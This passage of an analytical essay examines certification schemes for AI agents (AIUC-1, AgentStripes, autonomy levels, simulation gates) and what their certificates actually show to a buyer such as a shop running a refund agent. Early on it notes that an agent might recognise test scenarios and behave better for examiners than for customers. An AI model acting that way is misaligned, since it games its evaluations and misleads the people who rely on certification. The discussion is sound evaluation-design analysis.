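A vendor that helps prepare the test environment knows roughly when the tests will happen and what they will cover. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* describes more than 5,000 adversarial scenarios based on real events. The Cloud Security Alliance says the tests measure performance in production, which should make it harder for a vendor to submit a special copy of its agent. But testers don't have to hide their requests among ordinary ones or vary the accounts they use.

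The vendor could therefore send the test traffic to a stronger model, and the agent might recognise the scenarios and behave better than usual. Recognition is less of a problem when the test simulates attacks, because an agent that recognises an attack and refuses to cooperate has done what the shop wants, provided it also recognises real attackers. A test for invented facts is more vulnerable, because the agent could check its answers more carefully for an examiner than for a customer.

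The requirements cover outside testers' qualifications and independence, and the vendor has to document both. They don't cover how realistic the tests are, so a shop that cares about realism has to ask the testers how closely their scenarios resemble its own customers' messages.

### What vendors disclose

At the end, the vendor gets a certificate, a badge for its website and a full report of the test results. Fin advises buyers to ask for the report because the badge doesn't show the scope or the version of the standard, which AIUC updates every quarter. Zeltser says buyers should also ask for evidence from the latest quarterly re-test, since the certificate reflects only the yearly audit.

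The vendor must also keep records of each test's scope, its results and any repairs. *Third-party testing of tool calls*, myctrl.tools' copy of one mandatory control, lists the expected evidence as a report with the method, the findings and the timetable for repairs. The requirements don't oblige the vendor to publish its failures.

Vendors fix the weaknesses found in testing before they receive the certificate, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits for AIUC-1. This is good for customers, but it makes the first results especially important, because a customer who sees only the final result can't tell whether the agent failed two tests at first or 200. If the testers repeated the same scenarios after the repairs, the vendor may have fixed only those cases and left similar ones untouched.

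### Commercial interests

AIUC wrote the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and gave many of them inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC has raised $40 million (Neely 2026, *AIUC $40m*).

AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused damage. The strength of that reason depends on how much of the loss AIUC would bear. If another insurer carried most of the risk and AIUC earned a commission, a failure would cost AIUC much less. Insurance losses are also more likely to come from a leak of customer records or an improper $50,000 payment than from many $20 mistakes, so the insurer may not care about the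 ordinary reliability that matters to a shop.

The vendor chooses and pays its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. An auditor known for strictness could lose customers to a quicker one, although a large accounting firm also has a reputation to protect. Sensiba lists Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind among the other auditing firms. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* also offers the audit of operational controls.

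Certified vendors want a sales advantage. Fin suggests displaying the badge in sales material, and ElevenLabs mentions the insurance it can now offer its customers. The software company BlackLine describes itself as the first "agentic financial operations platform" to receive the AIUC-1 certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Nearly everyone who explains AIUC-1 in public earns something from it, and Zeltser's article is one of the few critical accounts.

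None of this shows that the tests are lax. Comparing certified and uncertified agents, as Edelman did for websites with and without trust seals, would be much more informative than looking at the issuer's incentives. In its submission, AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers can produce "correlated false confidence".

### AgentStripes and the strength of evidence

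A vendor can document a safeguard that its software lacks, or build one that fails in use. Naik and colleagues, at the Indian company Algen.AI, therefore score the safeguard and the evidence for it separately.

AgentStripes covers 40 capabilities in 12 areas. One of them is that a run can't continue without limit. Each capability gets a rating from 0 to 3 and an evidence grade, which ranges from documentation at the bottom to independent testing at the top. The procedure then has three steps:

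1. Fixed tools collect evidence about one release, and language models rate it.
2. A formula combines the ratings into a score, giving more weight to more serious matters. Every 12.5 points earn one stripe, up to seven.
3. Three sets of minimum requirements, called gates, can hold the release at a lower level than its score would earn.

A release can earn one or two stripes with documents and code alone. For three or more, someone has to show the safety behaviours in actual runs. For example, a refund agent whose manual states a $100 limit could not earn more than two stripes until a recorded run showed the limit working.

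The researchers tried the scheme on 30 public agents written in Python, using only their code and documents. Without evidence from runs, none could exceed two stripes:

| Result | Agents |
|---|---|
| Two stripes | 1 |
| One stripe | 17 |
| Undecided | 12 |

The judges couldn't decide on 12 agents because they hadn't seen the files they needed, so those agents may have had the safeguards. A level is a lower bound, so an agent with one stripe may be much better than its level suggests. Naik and colleagues treat the results as information about their method rather than about the quality of the 30 agents.

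The most useful result for an issuer is how often a second assessment agreed with the first. When the judges saw the same evidence again, 27 of 30 levels stayed the same, but when the evidence changed, only 11 of 22 did. The judges were fairly consistent, but the level depended heavily on which files they saw. A vendor that chose the files could therefore influence its own grade without changing the agent's code. Agreement between language models also doesn't prove that they are right, and human experts might rate the same evidence differently.

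The gates determined the levels, and the weights in the score made no difference. The choice of gates therefore matters a lot, and the researchers revised their rules after seeing the first results. They have not yet calibrated the scheme or validated its levels, so nobody knows whether an agent with four stripes causes fewer accidents than one with two, though they have proposed a study to find out.

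Even a validated level could support only claims about engineering, such as that a safeguard exists and has worked. That helps with limits on what the agent can do, but it would not give the refund agent's error rate. Performance benchmarks can measure error rates but often leave out safeguards. Naik and colleagues searched the descriptions of 103 agent benchmarks and found that few appeared to cover authorisation (eight), consequential actions (11) or the security of memory (three).

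### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user, who may be a person or another agent:

| Level | The user's role | For refunds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | An employee handles the request and asks the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | The employee and the agent divide the work |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the employee for advice |
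| 4 | Approver | The agent does the work, and the employee approves important steps |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone, and the employee can only watch or stop it |

A certificate for level 4 is a limit claim. It is useful to a shop only if the agent acts at that level and no higher, which means it never sends a payment without any required approval. As with the $100 limit, the evidence is much stronger if the payment tool enforces the approval than if the agent is only told to ask for it.

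Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from ability. A very capable agent may have to ask before every action, while a simple one that only does sums can run unsupervised. The certificate therefore does not measure how often the agent's decisions are right. A level 4 refund agent could recommend the wrong amount every time, and the shop would rely entirely on the employee to catch the error.

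A single level also describes the refund agent poorly. The agent pays small refunds on its own, as at level 5, but passes larger ones to an employee, who must at least approve them. A certificate that gave a level for each kind of action would be more accurate, though longer.

### A simulation gate

Tuan and Sanyal start from a formal statement of what an agent may do, which they call its operational envelope. It covers the actions the agent may take, the subjects it may deal with, the safety rules that must hold in every run, the regulations that apply, and the agent's degree of independence. A program then generates test scenarios from a structured description of the industry and its laws. For each regulation, it generates at least two scenarios, one in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should catch a violation. For each numerical limit, it adds cases just below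 and just above the limit, which for the refund agent might be requests for $99 and $101.

The resulting certificate covers one version of the agent and has a verdict of Approved, Conditional or Rejected. Agents that act more independently are tested on more scenarios and must meet a higher pass mark.

An incident at a Vietnamese bank suggests why this could help. An agent that screened new customers handled 27 cases correctly in a trial alongside the bank's normal process but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. At the gate, the problem was traced to a setting that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A general test might not have included any Vietnamese names.

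In the main experiment, a pilot with 1,800 scenarios, the method covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for a common method based on invented customer types. The method had no statistically reliable advantage over asking a language model to write scenarios. More than half of the requirements went untested, so a perfect score would provide no evidence about whether an agent meets those requirements.

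The pass marks are 95% for approval and 80% for conditional approval, so an approved refund agent could fail one scenario in 20, and a conditionally approved one could fail one in five. The shop allows only one error in 200. Simulated cases may be harder than real ones, so the failure rate at work could be lower, but the certificate wouldn't show by how much.

A percentage suits the safety rules even less, because under Tuan and Sanyal's definition a run stays within the envelope only if every step obeys every rule. The gate would need a separate check that rejects an agent for any violation, and even a result with no violations would cover only the scenarios the gate generated.

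### Certificates for firms

Some certificates concern the company that builds, tests or uses an agent. ISO 42001, an international standard, covers how a company manages its AI systems. SOC 2, a common type of audit report in the US, covers a service company's general controls, such as those that protect customers' data. CREST accredits security firms for AI penetration testing, in which the firm attacks a client's system to find its weaknesses. Testing by an accredited firm doesn't by itself make the client's agent safer, because the client may ignore serious faults that the firm finds.

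The external audits that six US AI companies accepted in 2026 also examine the companies. They may show whether a developer follows its own safety procedures, but a shop can't use them to work out how often an agent built on that developer's model sends the wrong refund.

Some products combine the two kinds of certificate. In October 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and AIUC announced a joint certification, which they called the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines SOC 2 and AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). A buyer should still read the two results separately, because an agent with good data security can make poor decisions about refunds.

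AIUC-1 covers both the vendor and the agent. It requires the vendor to have an acceptable-use policy and a record of where data is processed. The vendor would still meet those requirements if it replaced the agent with a worse one, but the results of the tool-call tests might no longer hold.

### Failure counts by date and version

None of these schemes publishes how often a certified agent failed, on which date and in which version. A shop would need all three. Suppose the refund agent takes a test of 1,200 representative requests each quarter, and its vendor changes the model before the third test:

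| Test | Version | Wrong decisions | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | A | 0 | 0.25% |
| June | A | 1 | 0.39% |
| September | B | 6 | 1.0% |

Together, the tests contain seven errors in 3,600 requests, which appears to support an error rate below 0.4%, low enough for the shop. But the shop can now rent only version B, and the evidence for B can't rule out an error rate twice the shop's limit. A badge that stayed valid from March to September would not show this difference.

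The record should include failed and abandoned tests, the results before any repairs, and the number of requests in each test. It also needs a fingerprint of the version and a list of any people or outside models that helped. For a limit claim, it should describe each violation as well as count it.

Much of this information should already exist. AIUC-1 requires vendors to document their test results and fixes, and AIUC recommends that banks record the exact configuration, the date and scope of each test, and any unresolved findings. Vendors could publish the counts without revealing the test questions, but the first to do so would look worse than competitors that show only a badge.
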